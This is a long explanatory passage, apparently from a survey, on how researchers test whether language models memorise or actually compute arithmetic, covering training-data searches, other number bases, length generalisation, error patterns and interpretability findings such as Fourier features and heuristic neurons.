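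A more direct method is to search the training data for the test questions. According to Razeghi and colleagues, GPT-3's developers looked for phrases such as "48 + 76 =" and "48 plus 76", found few, and argued that memorisation was unlikely to explain the model's arithmetic. Razeghi and colleagues consider such a search insufficient because accuracy in their own experiments varied with how often a single number from the question appeared in the training data.

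*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, from November 2026, includes a more extensive search. It studies Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers have published its training data. The search covered 2,581,998 records from post-training, the stages that turn a general text predictor into an assistant. In these stages, Olmo 3 learned from example answers, preferences between answers, and rewards for correct ones. An equation counted as found if it appeared in exactly the same form, either in the model's input or together with its answer.

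The test used 98 different equations at each length. The search found 76 of the two-digit equations, one of the four-digit equations and none of the six-digit equations. The four-digit match was 9999 + 1 = 10000, the kind of striking sum that people write more often than a random one.

These results are most useful alongside the model's scores. After the first stage of post-training, Olmo 3 got 68.2% of six-digit sums right, averaged over direct answers and written reasoning. None of those sums were in the post-training data. Some could still have been in the data for pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage, which the search did not cover. But there are about 8.1 × 10¹¹ pairs of six-digit numbers, and a list of their sums would take about 17 terabytes. Two-thirds of a mostly random selection are very unlikely to have been in the pretraining data, so Olmo 3 must have calculated most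 of these answers somehow, even if it used memorised parts.

The two-digit results are harder to interpret. Olmo 3 got at least 97.7% of these sums right at every stage of post-training, so it must have solved most of the 22 equations that the search did not find. That could be evidence of calculation, but the model could also have seen those equations elsewhere, since pretraining data could easily contain all 8,100 two-digit sums. An exact search also misses a sum that is written in words, told as a story or given with its two numbers in the opposite order. Finding an equation is weak evidence of memorisation, since a model may have seen a sum and still calculate it.

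The study also has a test that doesn't depend on finding the equations. It pairs the original 384 test problems with 1,084 rewrites that have the same answer and the same pattern of carries. For example, 47 + 38 and 46 + 39 both make 85 and both carry from the units column. A model that calculates column by column should be about equally accurate on both, whereas a model that has memorised only one should do better on that one. This avoids the main weakness of the frequency test, because the two sums hardly differ in difficulty. The test is less useful for two-digit sums, where the model may have memorised both versions.

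Some of Olmo 3's scores suggest that familiarity helps even with longer sums. It scored highest, at 96.8% to 100%, on sums in which a carry passes through every column. It scored lowest, at 65.6% to 73.8%, on sums that look as if they will produce a long run of carries but don't. Long runs of carries usually make sums harder for a person adding on paper, but the answer to a sum like 9999 + 1 is easy to recall or guess from its form. A test that uses long carries to make sums harder may therefore make them easier for a model.

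### Changing the rules

Testers can also change the rules of the task, so that they don't need to know what was in the training data. If a model has learned a general method for adding, it should be able to adapt it to another number base. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 25 and 47 in base 9, start with the units, which add up to twelve. That is one nine and three left over, so the answer ends in 3 and the 1 is carried. The next digit is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, which makes the answer 73, where base 10 gives 72.

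Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four models 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. In the bases other than 10, they used only sums whose answer differed from the base-10 answer, so a model that ignored the instruction would always be wrong. To check that the models understood the instruction, they also asked which number comes next in each base. In base 9, for example, 20 follows 18. The best of the models was the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Its accuracy was as follows:

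| GPT-4's task | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, direct answer | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Addition, written reasoning | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Addition, written reasoning after 16 solved examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| Naming the next number | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |

GPT-4 passed most of a check on whether it understood base 9, but got fewer than a quarter of the base-9 sums right when it answered directly. The check, which asked for the number after a given one, is essential for interpreting scores on the sums. Half of its questions used numbers ending in 0, where the next number is the same in any base, so a model that ignored the base would score about 50%. Claude 1.3, another 2023 model, scored 47.5% on the check in base 9 and 0.2% on the sums. Its failure on the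 sums is therefore weak evidence about whether it could adapt a method of adding.

The differences between bases also suggest that familiarity matters. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10, but GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which Wu and colleagues think are more common in its training data. They call this a memorisation-like effect. In base 8, GPT-4 was less accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. A model that had memorised answers but could not derive them might behave this way, though Wu and colleagues also suggest that telling a model to think step by step can make it overcomplicate an easy problem.

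Wu and colleagues found another possible sign of memorisation when they tested longer numbers. With written reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy in base 10 fell from 98.2% on two-digit sums to 83.4% on four-digit sums, while in base 9 it fell from 38.6% to 14.6%. They argue that extra digits reduce accuracy less when a model has memorised the answers. Memorisation could explain the two-digit results, but GPT-4 had probably not seen most of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. A well-practised method would also lose less accuracy on longer sums than a barely practised one.

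The solved examples are the best evidence that GPT-4 wasn't simply reciting. With 16 of them, its accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. Sixteen sums can't supply the answers to 1,000 others, so the model must have had a method it could adapt. The remaining gap of about 11 points shows that it still used the method less reliably than in base 10. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist.

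Adults who add easily in base 10 would probably be slower and make more mistakes in base 9, but that would not show that they had memorised all their base-10 sums. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse under a time limit, but hypothesise that they could manage with enough time to think and check. They did not test any people.

Someone adding on paper relies on memorised single-digit sums, and in base 9, 36 of the 81 single-digit sums have a different written answer. A person who knows that 5 + 7 is 12 has to suppress that answer and write 13. So a lower score in base 9 may mean only that the model memorised the single-digit sums, while its method of working through the columns was general. The bases may also differ in difficulty. Wu and colleagues note that base 11 has an extra digit, and that sums in base 9 are longer on average.

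Reversing the order in which a model writes the digits of an answer doesn't change the single-digit sums it needs. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Olmo 3 had to write the answers to ordinary base-10 sums backwards, starting with the units. This should suit a model that adds the columns from right to left, because it can write each digit as soon as it has added that column. But reversing the order lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 22.7% when the model was tested after the first stage of post-training, and from 85.9% to 56.9% after the last. The two conditions used different sums, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Olmo 3's ability to add depended partly on writing the answer in the usual order.

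*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (October 2026) gave models much more room to work in an unfamiliar base. It tested eight openly available reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering: four from DeepSeek, two from Alibaba's Qwen family, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. All have since been superseded. The models added and multiplied numbers of one to ten digits in base 7 and base 10. The base-7 prompt stated which digits to use and when to carry. The models had 32 attempts at each problem, and each attempt could run to 10,240 tokens.

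The combinations of model, base, operation and length made 320 conditions. In base-10 addition, every model solved every problem at least once, even with ten digits. Base-7 multiplication was the hardest of the four tasks. On average, 40% of its problems remained unsolved after all 32 attempts, and in 33 of its 80 conditions more than half remained unsolved. Larger values can't explain this, because the base-7 numbers were smaller than the base-10 ones.

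Repeated attempts help to distinguish an unreliable method from no method. On three-digit addition in base 7, the smallest DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved only 4 of the 50 problems at its first attempt but 49 within 32 attempts. Such a sum has nearly 600 possible answers, so 32 random guesses per problem would solve only about 5% of the problems. The model is also unlikely to have memorised many three-digit sums in base 7. It could evidently add in base 7, but usually made a mistake somewhere. A tester who saw only the first attempts might have concluded that it could add only in base 10.

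The same model solved none of the base-7 multiplications with seven or more digits in 32 attempts. The token limit, rather than the unfamiliar base, may have caused some of these failures by cutting the working short, so they don't show that the model had no method. Base-7 multiplications took an average of 7,391 tokens, against 2,702 for base-10 additions. In at least one of the 320 conditions the average was 10,240, so practically every attempt reached the limit.

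### Training a model from scratch

Frequency counts, searches and changes of base all leave some doubt about what a model has seen. Researchers can remove that doubt by training a model themselves. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained four very small models on addition and subtraction with the numbers 0 to 9. They withheld the four of the 200 possible problems that combine 5 and 7 (5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5), though the models saw both digits in other problems. Each model had ten attempts at each withheld problem.

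| Parameters | Accuracy on all 200 problems | Correct attempts at withheld problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 100% | 40 of 40 |
| 5,260 | 98% | 0 of 40 |
| 19,940 | 98% | 0 of 40 |
| 10.63 million | 98% | 0 of 40 |

The three larger models solved all 196 problems they had trained on and none of the withheld ones, so their 98% score doesn't show that they had learned to add and subtract single digits. The smallest model did solve the withheld problems. Barron and White argue that it was too small to store the answers separately and so had to find a pattern. In a separate experiment, they trained models of the same four sizes on 50 sentences naming capital cities, which can only be memorised. The smallest got 8.2% right, and the others got 100%.

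The smallest model had not learned a general method either. When Barron and White gave it problems with numbers up to 19, leaving out those with only single digits, it got 0% of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions right. It had written two-digit answers in training but had never seen a two-digit operand. Its success with 5 and 7 had come from filling a gap inside the range it knew, which is close to Barron and White's own interpretation of narrow extrapolation within the training domain. The perfect score on the withheld problems alone would have looked like evidence that the model could add.

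The experiment has two weaknesses. The four withheld problems involve a single pair of digits, and two of them are the same sum in a different order. Barron and White also tested each model every 250 steps during 30,000 steps of training and reported its best score, which included the withheld problems. They therefore chose which version of the smallest model to report partly by how well it did on the problems meant to test it. The larger models had the same advantage and still failed, and an extra run of 1.5 million steps did not help the largest one.

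These results do not show that large models generally memorise arithmetic while small ones learn it, because there were so few training problems that any model with enough parameters could easily memorise them. The largest model here had about 54,000 parameters for every training problem, and the smallest had about seven. The small model in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, described earlier, solved most of the withheld problems, but it trained on binary numbers of up to seven digits, which form only 16,384 pairs. Commercial models have far more parameters, but they are also trained on a much greater variety of sums. Even a model with a trillion parameters would have only one for every 81 million pairs of ten-digit numbers.

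## Does exact arithmetic carry over to longer numbers?

Adding two 50-digit numbers takes the same steps as adding two five-digit numbers, only more of them. A tester can therefore create new problems by lengthening the numbers, without changing the rule. Other out-of-domain tests change more than the length. A new number base, for example, changes the single-digit sums, and a new script changes the symbols. Researchers use the term "length generalisation" for success on numbers longer than those in the training data.

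Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, connect tests on longer numbers with a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Suppose someone has only added numbers below 57. Their answers all fit addition, but they also fit a rule Kripke called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The answers can't show which rule the person was following. Similarly, a language model's correct answers on short numbers don't establish that it follows the rule for addition. Testing it on longer numbers can rule out some rival rules, but never all of them, because every test stops at some length.

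Barman and colleagues expect a model that has learned the rule to keep working on longer numbers, or at worst to lose accuracy gradually. A sudden collapse just beyond the training range would suggest that the model had learned something specific to that range. They acknowledge that length is an imperfect test, because a model also has to represent a longer numeral before it can apply any rule to it.

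### Where column addition goes wrong

To add 4637 and 2858 on paper, a person lines up the digits from the right and works leftwards. The units give 7 + 8 = 15, so the answer ends in 5 and 1 carries. The tens give 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. The hundreds give 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4 and carries 1. The thousands give 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 7495.

One possible mistake in adding 4637 and 2858 is to misalign them. Shifting 4637 one place to the left gives 46370 + 2858 = 49228. Another is to get a carry wrong. In the correct sum, 7495, the tens column comes to 9, just short of a carry, and someone who carried anyway would write 7595. If the second number is 2868, the tens column comes to exactly 10 and the answer is 7505, but someone who forgot to carry would write 7405. Bie and colleagues use the term "close carries" for cases where a column comes to 9 or 10. These are difficult for a language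 model because it writes the answer from left to right, so it has to work out each carry before it has written the columns that produce it.

### Sums of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie and colleagues gave 100 sums at each length up to 100 digits to six models that have since been superseded: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B. Both numbers in a sum had the same length, and the prompt asked for just the answer. The marking was lenient, ignoring commas and, if a response contained several numbers, counting the one closest to the right answer.

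As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most models were already making a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits, though models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. The Gemini version usually calculated the sum with a short program, and it made its few errors when it didn't use the program or miscopied the result.

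Most of the wrong answers fit two patterns. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time. They counted an answer as a close-carry error if its first wrong digit was off by one in the way a mistaken close carry would produce. Together, these two kinds of error accounted for 62.9% of GPT-5's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct one and sometimes thousands of digits long.

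GPT-5 did better on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, and the difference was clearest for longer numbers. Nothing in column addition makes 33 digits easier than 34, but when tokens hold three digits each, a 34-digit number leaves only one digit in the last token. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 made misalignment errors that followed the same three-digit cycle, and they most often shifted a number by three places, the width of a full token. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to read one digit per token, showed no such cycle and usually shifted numbers by one place. The test therefore partly measured how well each model kept track of its tokens.

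### A general method that sometimes slips

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of the close-carry errors. Suppose that a language model gets everything right except that it mishandles each close carry with probability p, independently of the others. If a sum has n close carries, then:

P(correct) = (1 − p)ⁿ

About 19% of the columns in a random sum are close carries, where the two digits plus any incoming carry total 9 or 10. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 9 add up to 8, 10 add up to 9 and 9 add up to 10, so 19 pairs produce a close carry whether or not there is an incoming carry. A 50-digit sum therefore has about 9.5 close carries on average, and a 100-digit sum about 19. If we assume the model has a 2% chance of getting each one wrong (p = 0.02), it would get about 0.98⁹·⁵ = 83% of 50-digit sums right and 0.98¹⁹ = 68% of 100-digit sums. At 1,000 digits it would get only about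 2% right, even though its method had not changed.

A model that carries out a general procedure unreliably can therefore produce a falling curve, so the curve alone does not show that the model has run out of memorised examples.

Bie and colleagues tested the idea on sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. They counted how many close carries each model got right before its first carrying error. If each close carry independently has probability p of an error, the chance of getting exactly i right before the first error is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The counts often matched this closely, particularly for Gemma 3 27B, though several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry. This supports independence within a sum, but it doesn't show whether p stays the same as sums get longer, because every sum had the same number of close carries. The test also left out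 misaligned answers, which were most of the errors for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, looked at how accuracy changes with length and found that a fixed chance of error for each token fits poorly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with written reasoning, on eight repetitive tasks that included addition and multiplication. In their account, small inaccuracies build up as a model processes a long run of similar tokens, and the answer goes wrong once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable values: a noise rate r, and a value q that reflects roughly how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. When q is 2, it simplifies to:

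P(correct) = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

Here c is the length of the task. This curve stays near 100% for longer than the independent-error curve and then falls faster, as an example with r set to 0.0001 shows:

| Digits | Independent errors (p = 0.02) | Accumulating noise (r = 0.0001, q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93% | 100% |
| 50 | 83% | 98% |
| 100 | 68% | 63% |
| 200 | 46% | 22% |

The full formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. When they rewrote the prompt to prescribe one method, without using the word "addition", the results fitted the formula. That supports their suspicion, but a good fit doesn't prove what causes the declines in accuracy, because the curve is flexible enough to fit many of them and a version in which the noise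 builds up more slowly fitted about as well.

Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, even with the method in the prompt. Raju and Netrapalli take such results as evidence of noise rather than failed reasoning. Barman and colleagues found something similar when they asked Llama 3.1 70B whether every number in a list was positive. An explicit procedure helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. They conclude that a model can have a description of a rule without being able to apply it reliably. The two accounts are compatible but predict different effects of length. Noise should reduce accuracy in much the same way whatever lengths the model was trained on, whereas a procedure tied to those lengths should fail near the longest of them.

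### When the training length is known

To see what happens at the edge, Barman and colleagues took existing small and medium-sized models and trained them further on 50,000 additions, so they knew the longest numbers in that training. They then tested the models on 2,000 sums in each range:

| Model | Longest numbers in the added training | Accuracy within that range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
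|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Lucie-7B got 98.6% of sums right for numbers of up to 30 digits, but only 13.6% for numbers of 31 or 32 digits. Independent errors at a constant rate per digit can't explain this drop, because they would have left about 97% of the longer sums correct. The model had evidently learned to add in a way that depended on the length of the numbers.

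Better internal information about numbers did not remove the problem. Barman and colleagues trained another version of Llama-3.2-1B with extra signals about the value of each number. A simple formula could then recover the last digit of the sum from the model's internal state 84.8% of the time, up from 12.7% for the ordinary version. The model's accuracy on numbers one or two digits longer than those in training rose from 0.1% to 26.7%, but it was still only 0.1% on numbers three or four digits longer.

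For commercial models, nobody outside the companies knows where the edge is. Ni split the *Number Cookbook* questions into in-domain and out-of-domain lengths, with these results for the early-2026 models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6:

| Score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match, in-domain | 76.6% | 82.2% |
| Exact match, out-of-domain | 40.2% | 50.0% |
| Digit match, in-domain | 89.5% | 88.2% |
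| Digit match, out-of-domain | 65.2% | 62.0% |

The boundary between the two ranges is an assumption, so the drop shows that longer problems were harder but not that they were unfamiliar. The scores are also averages over all the benchmark's tasks and notations, including comparing numbers and counting digits. Ni found that models did better on tasks such as comparison and conversion than on tasks that require a procedure, such as arithmetic. The gap between the two groups widened from about 19 points in-domain to 27 out-of-domain, so the overall averages understate the difficulty models have with arithmetic. Extended reasoning can shrink the drop, as it did for Gemini 3.

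Since a correct answer has every digit right, the digit-match scores and the share of correct answers together imply that GPT-5.4's wrong answers had about 55% of their digits right in-domain and 42% out-of-domain. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures are about 34% and 24%. A single mistaken carry in a long sum would usually leave nearly all the digits right, so many of the errors must have been larger than that. However, some of the tasks have short answers, where one wrong digit lowers the score more.

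### Why multiplication fails sooner

Adding two n-digit numbers takes n columns, but multiplying them takes n² single-digit products, which then have to be added up. That makes 9 products for three-digit numbers, 25 for five-digit and 100 for ten-digit. The carries are also larger. When two numbers are added, a column never carries more than 1. In 99 × 99, the tens column contains 81 + 81, plus 8 carried from the units, which makes 170, so 17 carries into the next column.

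Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications to answer directly. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% right when both numbers had two digits, 2.6% when both had three, and 0.8% when one had three and the other four. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B did better, getting 26.5% right when both numbers had three digits and 56.4% right overall.

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were only 1.1% off on average. In the tens column, 92.7% of its wrong digits matched the right digit in being odd or even, compared with about 44% for random wrong digits. In the two highest columns, most wrong digits were off by one. The model wasn't guessing at random, but its errors did not fit the noisy-carry explanation that other researchers had proposed for addition. The odd-even pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models.

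Larger models can multiply slightly longer numbers before they fail. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solved more than 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but the leading models could not do five-digit ones.

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, studied this decline in more detail. They presented the same 10,000 multiplications as text, as images and, where a model allowed it, as audio. They also tested versions with the numbers written as words. They measured difficulty by arithmetic load, C, which is the total number of digits multiplied by the number of non-zero digits. For 47 × 36, the load is 4 × 4 = 16. For 4000 × 3000, it is also 16 (8 × 2), because zeros require little work.

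For each model and format, they fitted a curve that predicts accuracy from the load:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ × C)))

For GPT-5.4 with ordinary numerals, β₀ was 11.08 and β₁ was −0.161, so predicted accuracy falls to 50% at a load of about 69. When both numbers have n digits and no zeros, the load is 4n², or 36, 64 and 100 for three, four and five digits. The fitted curves then give these accuracies:

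| Model (numerals as text) | Load at 50% accuracy | Three digits each | Four digits each | Five digits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53 | 91% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 90% | 21% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 99% | 68% | 0.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 97% | 72% | 8% |

These percentages are rough because they come from smooth curves that explained only part of the variation in the results. But they fall more steeply than independent errors would predict. If GPT-5.4 got 68% of four-digit multiplications right and had the same chance of error in each single-digit product, it should get about 55% of five-digit ones right, but the curve gives less than 1%. A likely reason is that five-digit multiplication takes more intermediate steps than these models did before answering.

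Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100, but it used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models and took over an hour for each format, while they took minutes. The comparison between models therefore partly reflects how much each one wrote. In further tests, Gemini's accuracy began to fall at a load of around 360, which corresponds to multiplying two ten-digit numbers with one zero each.

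In separate checks, models recognised the numbers more than 99% of the time in every format, including in problems they could not solve, so reading the numbers was not the main difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 50% accuracy at almost the same load for text (53.4), images of numerals (52.9) and audio (54.0). Format mattered more for some other models. Grok 4.20's 50% threshold fell from 69.9 for numerals in text to 50.8 for images of number words. Since it could read those words, it must have had more trouble calculating with numbers in that form.

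### Attempts to extend the range

Researchers have tried to improve length generalisation by changing how models write numbers or keep track of digits. One early method was to train models to write answers backwards, units first, so that they work out each carry before they need it. Ni reports that this produced nearly perfect addition in models trained that way from the start. Existing models may not benefit, and asking one to reverse its answers can make it much worse, as the tests of Olmo 3 showed.

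Abacus embeddings, introduced in 2024, add a signal to each digit that marks its position within its number, so the model can match units with units and tens with tens. Combined with a network that passes its data through the same layers repeatedly, they allowed models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits to handle 100-digit numbers. Ni argues that such changes often can't help models that have already been trained. Barman and colleagues got somewhat more encouraging results when they added a similar signal to the existing model Qwen3-0.6B and trained it on sums of up to 20 digits. Accuracy rose from 0% to 72.9% at 21 or 22 digits, and from 0% to 34.2% at 23 or 24. The signal doesn't encode carrying, so losing track of the columns must have caused much of the original failure. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains networks with repeated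 layers on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits and tests them on up to 60.

A prompt can also help a model track which column each digit belongs to. Raju and Netrapalli prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that 347 becomes 3x² + 4x + 7 and the power of x shows each digit's column. With this prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

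In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI coding agent write an adding procedure directly into two small Qwen2.5 models as new weights (the numbers that determine what a network computes), without any training. The agent could run the models only on sums of up to 12 digits, and for longer sums it could see only overall accuracy scores. In all ten attempts, the finished model got every test sum right, with 100 sums at each length from 1 to 30 digits. For comparison, he trained the larger model on 25,600 sums of up to 12 digits using LoRA, a common method that adjusts a small set of added weights. The trained model got 91.5% of sums right up to 12 digits, 13.0% from 13 to 20 digits, and none from 21 to 30. He notes that LoRA isn't the best training method for long numbers, but the contrast shows that even a small model can hold a procedure that works well beyond the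 lengths it was developed on, though it is difficult to get ordinary training to produce one.

Yet the written procedures are not quite addition either. Each works out a carry from a limited number of previous columns, so it can fail when five to eight columns in a row, depending on the version, each add up to 9. A random test set of this size has only about a one-in-four chance of containing even a run of five. Like Kripke's "quus", the procedures agree with addition on nearly every sum that anyone is likely to try, so a tester would have to choose the numbers deliberately to find the difference.

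## What happens inside a model when it adds?

Different methods of adding can give the same answers to every sum in a test, so some researchers look inside the network while it works to find out which method a model uses. They have found that most general-purpose models examined so far estimate the size of the sum, separately work out properties such as its last digit, and combine the results. This differs from both looking up stored sums and following the column procedure that children learn at school.

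### Reading and changing activations

A language model has a stack of layers, usually dozens. Each token has a vector, which every layer updates in two steps. The first step, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the equals sign in "36 + 59 =" can include information about both numbers. The second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each vector separately with thousands of simple units called neurons. The values of the vectors and neurons for a particular input are called activations. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to score every possible next token.

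Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict something such as the sum from the model's activations alone. Another tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer, which shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. Neither tool can show that the model uses the information found. A probe, for example, may detect something that plays no part in the answer.

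To find out whether a component of a model helps to produce an answer, researchers change its activations. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used a method called activation patching. They gave models problems such as 226 − 68 and replaced one component's activations with those from an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17. If the model then becomes less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that component helps to produce the answer. In a related method, ablation, researchers set activations to zero or to their average and see what the model can no longer do.

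Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention components in Llama 3 8B carried the numbers and the operation to the last token. MLPs in the second half of the network then produced the answer, which a probe could read reliably only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. Each number was small enough to be a single token, so the model did not have to line up separate digits.

### A rough size and a remainder

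Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, after which it correctly answered 99.7% of the sums they had withheld. They used the logit lens to read a prediction from each layer and found that the model approached the answer gradually. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, the prediction was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer.

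For 15 + 93 = 108, some components raised the scores of numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a given number, such as even numbers or numbers ending in 8. Zhou and colleagues described these patterns as waves along the number line, or Fourier features. A wave that repeats every two numbers separates even from odd, and one that repeats every ten distinguishes last digits. A wave that repeats only after hundreds of numbers changes too slowly to separate neighbours, but it indicates rough size.

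The researchers then removed either the slow or the fast waves from parts of the network:

| Waves removed | From the MLPs | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (rough size) | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Fast (remainders) | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

The percentages are the accuracy that remained. The rough size of the answer depended mainly on the MLPs, while remainders depended more on attention, although the MLPs could partly make up for its loss. The errors fitted this division. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in attention, it was off by less than 6.

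The fast waves came from the model's earlier training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on sums alone, it developed no fast waves and reached 94.4% accuracy, with frequent off-by-one errors. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached only 54.0% from scratch, but 100% when the researchers gave it number vectors from a model trained on text. The waves can also appear without training on text. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that when models learn addition from scratch, the tokenizer determines whether they develop these waves.

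Zhou and colleagues suspected that larger commercial models work in a similar way, because all the errors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made on these sums were multiples of ten. This is weak evidence, because a model that used the column procedure but failed to carry into the tens would also be off by ten.

### Adding by rotation

If a model represents numbers as waves, it still needs a way to add them. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that it does so much as a clock adds hours. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they could approximate a number a inside these models with nine values, a itself and four pairs:

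cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair gives a position on a circle that takes T steps to go round. Combining a circle with the steadily increasing value a makes a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Circle (T) | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
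|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The last circle would be enough if the model could place the angle exactly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would change the answer. They are 36° apart on the circle for last digits, which leaves much more room for error.

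To test whether GPT-J used the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's full vector for a number with the nine-value approximation. This restored 86% of the full vector's effect on the right answer's score. A polynomial approximation restored only 37%, and a helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no useful effect. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 appeared to build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turned it into an answer.

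Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that rotates one number by the other, so the clock is partly a hypothesis. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. On three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a standard statistical summary of the vectors. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that use Fourier features to compute a sum. The researchers had to multiply their change by ten to steer the model towards a different answer, which suggested to them that these features alone may not fully control the answer.

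A general mechanism need not be reliable. GPT-J got only 80.5% of these two-digit sums right. It also multiplied common numbers far more accurately than rare ones, so we can infer little about one operation from evidence of a method for another.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B. They found that in Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Many of these neurons acted as heuristics, partial cues that favour some answers over others. One neuron responded strongly to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to a remainder, a pattern of digits, or the size of one operand.

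These cues can give the answer together, though none can alone. For 226 − 68, a cue for results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. If other cues point to even numbers and numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, only 158, 168 and 178 remain, and one more cue about size could narrow these to 158.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons in Llama 3 8B to at least one kind of heuristic. When they switched off all the neurons of one kind, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the heuristic, and by less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match each problem, reduced accuracy almost to zero. They concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics", many memorised rules that work together, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

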